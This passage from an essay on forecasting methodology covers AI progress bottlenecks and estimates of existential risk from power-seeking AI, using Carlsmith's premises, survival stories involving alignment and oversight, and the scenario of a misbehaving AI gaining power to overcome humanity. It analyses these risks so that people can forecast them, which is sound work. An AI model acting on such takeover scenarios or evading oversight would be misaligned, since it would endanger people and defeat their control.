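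People disagree about the cause of the sudden improvement. Huxiu reports that OpenAI researchers have said important ideas for pretraining GPT-6.2 Astra came out of discussions with Codex, the company's own coding agent. That would be the beginning of the feedback loop that Davidson describes. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) offers a more ordinary explanation, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and, once it solved the problem, could apply all the research accumulated in that time at once and use compute that had since become available. In that case, the improvement is mostly catching up, and the pace should drop once the backlog is gone.

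Both causes could be at work, and the second seems hard to dismiss because the faster trend has lasted less than a year. The measurement may also be partly responsible. Mowshowitz mentions that OpenAI used little test data and changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. He also mentions that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts this.

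A similar dispute concerns the capabilities that reasoning models brought. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of the blogger's short posts, observes that OpenAI's progress on a capability index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Anthropic may have benefited from reasoning training a year later than OpenAI did, though many people credit its speed-up to AI agents helping with research. If agents were the cause, one might expect a company that had already sped up once to speed up again, but each company had only one doubling.

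### Whether anyone named the escapes in advance

| Predicted limit | How developers got past it | Was the route known beforehand? | Did it need more compute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good text runs out by 2026 (forecast in 2022) | Better filtering, AI-written data, practice on checkable tasks | Only in general terms | Little for filtering, a lot for the others |
| Pretraining gains level off (reported in late 2024) | Reasoning models | Yes, o1 was two months old | Yes, both in training and for each answer |
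| OpenAI's pretraining loss barely falls (2023 to early 2026) | Disputed: delayed research, larger runs, help from AI | Experts disagreed about whether pretraining could improve | Unknown |

According to the 2022 forecast, a shortage of text might slow growth unless developers used data much more efficiently or found new sources. That was correct, but "new sources" could cover almost anything. Two years later, the revised forecast listed three ways around the shortage: synthetic data, learning from fields with more data, and greater efficiency. Someone who had put a probability on each would have had a useful list, but reinforcement learning on checkable problems, which turned out to be very important, fits it only loosely.

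A forecaster who asked experts in 2025 whether pretraining would recover would have heard conflicting answers. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) gave reasons to doubt that more pretraining compute was still worth much, while Raschka kept saying that year that pretraining had not reached a plateau. So the record gives some support to assigning probability to unlisted or unfashionable routes, but it doesn't show that anyone could have estimated those probabilities well.

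Growing compute is the obvious common cause of these successes. Redwood Research estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs was growing about 3.5-fold a year, or roughly 1,800-fold over six years. Early reasoning models were cheaper to train than that growth might suggest. DeepSeek said the reinforcement learning for its R1 model cost only about $294,000, on top of several million dollars for the underlying model. But the cost rose quickly as developers used more reinforcement learning. According to *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, it was using almost as much compute as pretraining by the time of xAI's Grok 4 in 2025. The post suggests that much of the gain came from this catching up, which can happen only once.

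Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up at about the time companies introduced reasoning models. Companies also increased reinforcement learning and the compute used for each answer in the same few months, so it is difficult to say which change was responsible. Three of the paper's four measures showed an acceleration; the exception was a test that allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools.

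The best evidence of a route that needs little extra compute comes from data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with every combination of public training methods and datasets from 2019 to 2025. At the same compute budget, six years of better data were worth a 12-fold increase in compute, and better models were worth 3.7-fold. The combined gain of about 44-fold is large but far below 1,800-fold. The experiment used very small training runs and left out companies' unpublished methods and data, so it may miss much of the progress. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* puts the gain from better algorithms and data at several-fold every year, perhaps tenfold, but includes the caveat that changing some assumptions could alter some estimates by nearly a factor of ten.

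OpenAI's loss record can't settle this because, as Raschka complains, its chart doesn't show how much compute each model used. Until the companies publish such figures, it's better to count the three cases in the table as close to one success, which happened while investment was multiplying the supply of compute. The cases also don't test Davidson's claim, because a software intelligence explosion requires progress to accelerate while compute stays roughly fixed, and compute hasn't stayed roughly fixed in any year since 2022.

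It is also unclear whether pretraining and reinforcement learning are two routes to better AI or two steps along one. This now matters in practice because Pachocki wants companies to agree on limits to pretraining loss until they understand and can monitor their models better. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, support the idea but think existing pretrained models may already be good enough for further reinforcement learning to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could probably build smarter AI without breaking the limit. If so, the limit would mainly push companies towards reinforcement learning. Raschka, however, describes pretraining as the foundation for later training, and the limit would hold back both if better reinforcement learning soon requires better pretraining.

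### Chips, power and money

Pretraining, reinforcement learning, synthetic data and automated AI researchers all run on the same kinds of chips in the same data centres. One company in Taiwan, TSMC, makes nearly all the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. A war or an export ban that cut off this supply would damage every route at once, and so would a shortage of electricity.

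In 2024 Epoch AI examined whether training runs could keep growing until 2030, given limits on power, chip production, data and the minimum time each training step takes. It concluded that a run about 10,000 times larger than GPT-4's would probably be feasible, with power as the tightest limit. These are all required steps, so the tightest limit sets the maximum size of a run, and doubling the supply of chips wouldn't help a company that had no electricity for them.

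Money may be the most important common cause because it pays for everything else. Redwood Research estimates that compute grows 3.5-fold a year because spending grows 2.6-fold and each dollar buys 1.35 times as much. If investors held spending flat, compute would grow by 35% a year and reach about 2.5 times today's level after three years, instead of 43 times.

The production function shows how much that could matter. Its ceiling is proportional to K, so with an r of −0.4 and an a of 0.5, three more years of the usual growth in compute would raise the ceiling from 5.7 to about 240 times today's pace. With flat spending, it would rise to only 14 times. Sceptics of a software explosion can therefore expect very fast progress without contradicting themselves, as long as spending keeps growing. People who expect an explosion have less reason to worry about a fall in investment if it comes after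 AI has automated AI research.

A shortage of chips or money would more often slow AI than stop it. Chips already in data centres would keep working, and scarcity would give researchers a reason to look for methods that need fewer chips. But those methods would have to make up for the lost growth in compute, which has helped every other route so far.

### Limits outside the laboratory

Even if developers get past every limit on research, other people still have to use the results, as the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish inventing a method from turning it into products, getting people to adopt those products, and changing organisations and laws to make good use of them. Each stage has its own speed limit, and they expect the whole process to take decades.

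Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a widely used hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. When outside researchers tested it, it missed two-thirds of the cases. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people are right to adopt AI slowly where mistakes are this harmful. Another of their examples is electricity, which did little for factories until their owners rebuilt them around electric motors. The motors existed decades before most factories made that change.

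This adds steps after the ones Davidson discusses, and extra routes within the laboratory can't make up for them. Suppose there is a 95% chance that developers build AI capable of most work within ten years and, if they do, a 40% chance that the economy adopts it widely in that time. The chance of both is then 38%, and raising the first figure to 99% increases it only to about 40%.

Forethought's data essay replies that the economy could adopt AI quickly if people wanted it to. If 1,000 people in each occupation recorded their work for four months, AI would have about 300 years of experience in every job. The essay also considers that companies may refuse to share what they know. In its example, three companies in the sandwich industry each make $1 a year. If all three sell their data to an AI company, the industry makes $9. If only two sell, it makes $5, but the third company can take $4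 of that because it controls the scarce missing data. An equal share of the $9 is $3, so each company would do better as the only one to refuse.

The essay predicts that two things will overcome such refusals. An AI company could promise to use a firm's data only for that firm, and competition would put pressure on any firm that still refused. These are plausible routes past one bottleneck, but they should work better for software companies than for hospitals. A hospital's competitors face the same regulators and also fear lawsuits, so competition may not make any of them move quickly.

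A transformed economy requires the stages outside the laboratory almost by definition, but a software intelligence explosion doesn't, because AI companies are their own first customers and have strong reasons to adopt their tools quickly. According to Huxiu, the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that OpenAI's agents could complete alone rose from 23% to 46% between March and October 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor would add that an AI needs power as well as intelligence to cause a catastrophe, and that people can withhold power by deploying AI carefully. Slow deployment is then a safeguard only if AI can't get that power another way.

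## How to combine steps and routes in one forecast

A forecaster can combine required steps and alternative routes as follows:

1. Fix the outcome and the date.
2. Ask of each step whether the outcome could happen without it.
3. Merge routes that share a mechanism.
4. Identify causes that several routes or bottlenecks have in common.
5. Estimate each probability given the successes and failures before it.
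6. Allow for routes and obstacles that nobody has named.
7. Compare the result with a direct guess at the whole question.

An invented forecast about household robots shows how much each of these can change the answer.

### The outcome, the steps and the routes

Suppose the question is whether, by the end of 2032, at least 100,000 American homes will have a robot that can clean an unfamiliar kitchen without help. Asking when household robots will "arrive" would be too vague, because the forecaster might picture a laboratory demonstration when judging one step and mass sales when judging the next.

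The date matters just as much. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord describes a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, of when AI will match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo considers 2028 the most likely single year, but he gives only a 27% chance of it happening by then. His probability reaches 50% in 2030, and he leaves more than a 10% chance that it happens after 2050. Every probability in the robot forecast therefore has to mean "in time for 2032". Estimating a date for each route and picking the earliest would introduce the bias that the MTAIR modellers warned about.

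The forecaster first lists four requirements: the robot must learn the work, its hands must survive years of use, regulators must permit it, and its price must fall below $10,000. But families could rent an expensive robot, so the low price isn't required. The forecaster drops it and keeps the other three as bottlenecks. Keeping price as a fourth step with a 50% chance would have wrongly halved the final probability.

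Each required step has two possible routes. Robots could learn from videos of people or by practising in simulation. Their fingers could be metal and motor-driven, or soft and air-driven. Regulators could approve the robots under existing rules, or Congress could pass a new law. The forecaster gives every route a 50% chance of working.

With only one route past each bottleneck, the chance of getting past all three would be 0.5³, or 12.5%. With two independent routes, the chance of getting past each bottleneck is 75%, and the chance of getting past all three is 0.75³, or 42%. "Simulation with better graphics" is a variant of a route already on the list, so the forecaster should merge the two. Counting it as a third independent way to learn would wrongly raise the total to 49%.

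Some overlaps are harder to see. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, looks for them in the four ways to survive AI that Cappelen and colleagues list. If each has a 50% chance of working, the risk of destruction is 6.25%. But people may well use aligned AI to oversee other AI, which they can't do if alignment has failed. Grossi therefore halves the chance that oversight works, to 25%, which raises the risk to 9.4%. If a third of oversight's original 50% chance depends on alignment and another third on banning research, the risk is 10.4%.

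Cappelen and colleagues already asked for the chance that oversight works *given* that everything else has failed. Someone who imagined that situation before answering 50% doesn't need to correct the estimate. Grossi's example is a warning to people who answer 50% because they have no idea and don't notice that the earlier failures have removed some of the ways oversight could work.

### Shared causes

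The two routes past a bottleneck may depend on the same thing. For example, learning from videos and learning in simulation might both require methods that cope with unfamiliar rooms. The forecaster can then use the shared-state model. Suppose the state has a 60% chance of being favourable, and each route has a 70% chance of succeeding if it is and a 20% chance if it isn't. Each route still has a 50% chance overall.

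At least one of the two routes works 91% of the time in the favourable state and 36% of the time in the unfavourable one. Across both states, the chance is 69%, compared with 75% if the routes were independent. If each bottleneck has its own separate state, the chance of getting past all three is 0.69³, or 33%.

Alternatively, one state might affect all three bottlenecks. Investment in robotics could be like this, because it pays for training, better hands and safety tests. The chance of success is then

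0.6 × 0.91³ + 0.4 × 0.36³ ≈ 47%

This last case links both the routes past each bottleneck and the bottlenecks themselves. We can separate the two effects by assuming that large companies pursue the first route past every bottleneck, start-ups pursue the second, and each group's funding is independent of the other's. The routes past any one bottleneck are then independent, but success at one bottleneck makes success at the next more likely, and the total is 49%.

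| | Bottlenecks independent of one another | Bottlenecks linked |
|---|---|---|
| Routes past each bottleneck independent | 42% | 49% |
| Routes past each bottleneck linked | 33% | 47% |

As in the earlier example with five bottlenecks, dependence among the routes past one bottleneck lowers the forecast, and dependence across bottlenecks raises it. A single shared state has both effects, and the number of bottlenecks determines which is larger. With one bottleneck, the shared state lowers the forecast from 75% to 69%. With two, it barely changes the forecast, from 56% to 55%, and with three it raises the forecast from 42% to 47%.

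A forecaster who finds hidden states unnatural can estimate the conditional probabilities directly. In the shared-state case, the chance of getting past the first bottleneck is 69%. The chance of passing the second is 80% if the first was passed, and the chance of passing the third is 86% if both earlier ones were. Within a bottleneck, the second route's chance of success falls from 50% to 38% if the first route has failed. If any of these figures seems wrong, the forecaster should change the model.

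Trying one route can also affect the others, whether or not the attempt succeeds. Grossi imagines that a frightening accident leads people to attempt a ban on AI research. Research loses its funding, but a powerful AI eventually appears anyway, mostly by improving itself, and the methods for controlling it are out of date. A forecaster should therefore estimate the chance that oversight works separately for a world that tried and failed to ban the research and a world that never tried.

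### Routes and obstacles nobody has named

The robot forecaster may have missed a route past one of the bottlenecks, or missed a bottleneck. Suppose that when both named routes past a bottleneck fail, a missed route has a 20% chance of working in the favourable state and a 5% chance in the unfavourable one. If all three bottlenecks share one state, this raises the forecast from 47% to 50%. If there is also a 20% chance that a missed bottleneck stops the robots, the forecast falls to 40%.

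The obstacle matters more here because it can prevent any success, whereas the unnamed routes help only when the named ones fail. Unnamed routes would matter more in a forecast with fewer named routes. With one named 50% route past each bottleneck, a 20% allowance for unnamed routes would raise the total from 12.5% to 22%.

Grossi doubts that anyone can choose such allowances sensibly, since people are bad at foreseeing what a technology will do. Bell Laboratories at first turned down a patent application for the laser because it saw no use for lasers in telephones. Adding an "other" way to survive AI, with a 50% chance of working, halves Cappelen and colleagues' 6.25% risk to 3.1%. If "other" contains four separate ways, each with a 50% chance, the risk falls to 0.4%.

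The second drop is avoidable. Someone who gave "other" a 50% chance as a whole shouldn't raise that to 94% just because it has four parts. But Grossi is right that the original 50% is hard to justify, and 5% might be as reasonable.

Dung (2025), in *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe*, similarly objects that people can't estimate the chance of possibilities they have never concretely imagined. Dung also describes a way humanity could survive that Cappelen and colleagues' list doesn't clearly cover. There might be many superhuman AI systems with bad goals, each unable to take over because the others would stop it.

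Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept this as a fifth way to survive, and they agree that their method gives only an upper limit on the risk. But they doubt that the missing ways to survive would lower it much. They compare the problem to estimating whether a friend will come to a party. The friend might be ill, get a better invitation or lose a babysitter, and it would be odd if the real reason for staying away were something else. The party is a poor guide to how complete the list of survival stories is, because hosts have seen many guests stay away but nobody has seen a civilisation live through the arrival of superintelligence.

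A forecaster can get some guidance on the size of the allowance for unlisted routes by counting how often experts' lists in old forecasts left out the route that worked, as Crookes's left out ammonia synthesis. This count will be rough, but it is better than picking a number for "other" just because the number looks modest.

### Comparing the result with a direct guess

Before breaking the question up, the robot forecaster wrote down a direct guess of 30%. The breakdown now gives 40%. Neither number is automatically better, and averaging them would hide the reason for the difference. The forecaster should look for something that influenced the guess but isn't in the breakdown, or the other way round. Adjusting the inputs just to make the two numbers match would make the breakdown pointless.

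A review of Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI shows how large such gaps can be. In 2023, superforecasters recruited by the forecasting company Good Judgment estimated the probability of each of his six premises and the overall chance of catastrophe by 2070. Their typical answers for the premises multiply to 0.2%, but their typical overall answer was 1%, five times as high. In response to other questions, they gave a 40% chance of AGI by 2070 and, if it came, a 6% chance that out-of-control AGI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. Together, these answers imply at least a 2.4% chance of such a catastrophe by 2200.

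Some of this difference is expected, because the typical answers were medians, and the product of several medians needn't equal the median of the products. The third figure also covers another 130 years. But quoting only the 0.2% would give a much lower risk than the superforecasters gave when they considered the whole question.

### Building the opposite case

Another check, which Soares recommended to Carlsmith, is to build a separate case for the opposite outcome. Eli Lifland, a forecaster who reviewed Carlsmith's report, objected to its framing of the task as avoiding a catastrophe. He would rather ask how humanity could reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely, as a strategy board game player looks for positions that nearly guarantee a win. In one such state, the leading developers might have agreed to slow down while using safer AI systems to police dangerous ones and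 do a great deal of alignment research.

Lifland thinks Carlsmith's framing makes the risk look too low because it draws attention to whether a particular AI system would take over, but lasting safety requires that nobody deploys one that would. If ten developers each have an independent 5% chance of deploying such a system, the chance that at least one does is 40%. A high probability of catastrophe can therefore be reasonable even when it sounds overconfident. Lifland's own figures for Carlsmith's six premises multiply to 30%.

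Carlsmith agreed that it matters whether humanity can reach a state in which nobody deploys such systems. But he thought estimating the chance of a good future more broadly would bring in too many other subjects, such as the misuse of aligned AI and disasters unrelated to AI. Lifland replied that a forecaster can leave those out and still ask which states would be stable enough to prevent a catastrophe.

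The probabilities of catastrophe by 2070 and lasting safety by then don't have to add up to 100%, because humanity might reach 2070 without a catastrophe and still be in danger. A forecaster can consistently give 30% to catastrophe and 40% to lasting safety if the remaining 30% goes to this third case.

For the robot question, which has only two outcomes, the forecaster imagines reaching the end of 2032 without the robots and makes fresh estimates of what went wrong. The forecaster gives a 45% chance that robots never learned the work, 15% that they learned it but their hands weren't good enough, 8% that they had the skill and the hands but lacked permission, and 9% that something else stopped them. These failures add up to 77%, and adding the 40% for success brings the total to 117%.

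The disagreement is mostly about skill. The original model implies a 29% chance that robots fail to learn the work, while the fresh estimate is 45%. After considering why robots struggle in unfamiliar rooms, the forecaster lowers the chance of a favourable state from 60% to 50% and decides that 45% was too high. The model now gives a 34% chance that robots fail to learn the work and, coincidentally, a 34% chance of success overall. The case for failure, using the same 34% chance of a failure to learn, comes to 66%, so the chances of success and failure add up to 100%.

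Dung suggests using the cases for and against an AI catastrophe to set limits on its probability. A list of ways it could happen gives a lower limit, because the list may be incomplete. A list of ways to survive gives an upper limit for the same reason. If the lower limit is above the upper one, at least one of the estimates is wrong.

This is a good test for errors, but the limits are only as reliable as the probabilities on the lists. Someone who overestimates the probability of every listed catastrophe hasn't found a lower limit. The two lists must also cover the same period. Carlsmith's premises cover only the period up to 2070, while Cappelen and colleagues consider whether alignment might fail over thousands of years.

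### Froolow's distributions on Carlsmith's steps

In 2022 a health economist who posts as Froolow argued in "Dissolving AI Risk" that forecasters should give each of Carlsmith's steps a range of probabilities instead of a single number. Froolow surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk and asked them to assume that someone invents AGI. Multiplying the average answers for each step gave a risk of 18.7%.

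Froolow then had a computer pick one person's answer at random for each step and multiply the answers together, and repeated this 5,000 times. Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used the same method to study why humanity has seen no sign of aliens. About half of Froolow's results were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or higher. Froolow concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is under 3%, and gave 1.6% as the best single estimate.

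The results cluster near zero because a high probability for one step can't make up for a very low probability for another. If four steps have a 60% chance each and a fifth has 10%, the product is 1.3%, and adding a sixth step with a 100% chance doesn't raise it.

However, the 1.6% is the geometric mean of the odds, which very low results pull down strongly. The probability of catastrophe that these simulations imply is their ordinary average, 9.6%. Suppose you are equally likely to be in a world where the risk is 1% or one where it is 49%. Your chance of disaster is 25%, but the geometric mean of the odds gives about 9%. Froolow defended the geometric mean as a sensible default for combining forecasts, but said that the spread of results mattered more than any average.

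Random picking also breaks any link between one person's answers to different steps. When Froolow kept each person's answers together, the ordinary average rose from 9.6% to 17.3%, close to the original 18.7%. So most of the apparent reduction in the average came from treating the answers as independent.

Erik Jenner objected that the result also depends on using a highly conjunctive model. Jenner expected the same survey and analysis to give a much higher risk with a highly disjunctive model, like Soares's, and thought that estimate would probably be too high.

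A small example supports the objection. Suppose there are three events, and each is equally likely to have a probability of 10% or 90%. If a catastrophe requires all three, half of the possible combinations give a risk below 1%. If any one of the three is enough, half give a risk above 99%. The uncertainty about each event is the same in both cases, so the clustering near zero or near certainty comes from the choice between AND and OR, and it is informative about AI only if that choice is right.

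The average risk in the example is 12.5% with AND and 87.5% with OR, the same as a forecaster would get by giving each event a 50% probability. Independent ranges don't change the overall probability, but they can help a forecaster decide what to study. In Froolow's simulations, one of the clearest differences between low-risk and high-risk worlds was whether a misbehaving AI could gain enough power to overcome humanity. The survey's experts and non-experts also disagreed most about this step.

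### Averaging over rival structures

Jenner suggests building several models when nobody knows which structure is right, and taking a weighted average of their results. Froolow had used only Carlsmith's model because no other published model had the probabilities the analysis needed. In a later essay, Froolow changed the structure to allow for the possibility that researchers solve alignment, or that some other disaster happens, before AI causes a catastrophe. This lowered the estimated risk from out-of-control AI from 9.8% to 6.7%.

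A rival model can also add routes. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* describes its model as partly disjunctive. It estimates the chances of several kinds of catastrophe, whether or not people lose control of AI, and then the chance of recovering from them. It concludes that an existential catastrophe is about as likely if people keep control as if they lose it. Carlsmith's premises leave out the catastrophes that happen while people keep control.

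*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, another part of the MTAIR project, describes software for combining such views. Users can adjust Carlsmith's probabilities and choose how much weight to give his model compared with broader arguments, such as the worry that humanity could stop being the most powerful species. If his model gave a risk of 9% and the broader arguments led to an estimate of 30%, a user who weighted the model three times as heavily would get about 14%.

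The MTAIR team treats conflicting models as competing experts, but warns against counting the arguments for a position, because many of them share assumptions. The same caution applies to weighting the models. A forecaster who gives each of five variants of Carlsmith's model the same weight as one very different model puts most of the weight on Carlsmith's structure, even though the variants aren't independent.

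Ord takes a similar approach to dates. He writes that people could do a lot worse than mixing the forecasts of Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil for when AI could replace 99% of current fully remote jobs. A mixture averages the probabilities that the three give to each year, so it keeps both the early and the late possibilities. Averaging their median dates would give a single year and hide how much they disagree.

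In the robot example, the forecaster might doubt whether permission is required, since companies might sell the robots before regulators decide. If permission isn't required, the forecast rises from 34% to 41%. Someone who is 70% sure that it is required should forecast 0.7 × 34% + 0.3 × 41%, or about 36%. Giving the doubt its own probability is better than vaguely raising the chance of getting permission, because other people can see the doubt and argue about it.

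The weight on each model should change as evidence arrives. Suppose a forecaster gives two models equal weight, and one implies a 20% chance of some event next year while the other implies 60%. If the event happens, the weights become 25% and 75%. If it doesn't, they become 67% and 33%. This method can't distinguish between models that differ only in what they imply for 2070, so it helps to work out what each one implies for the next year or two.
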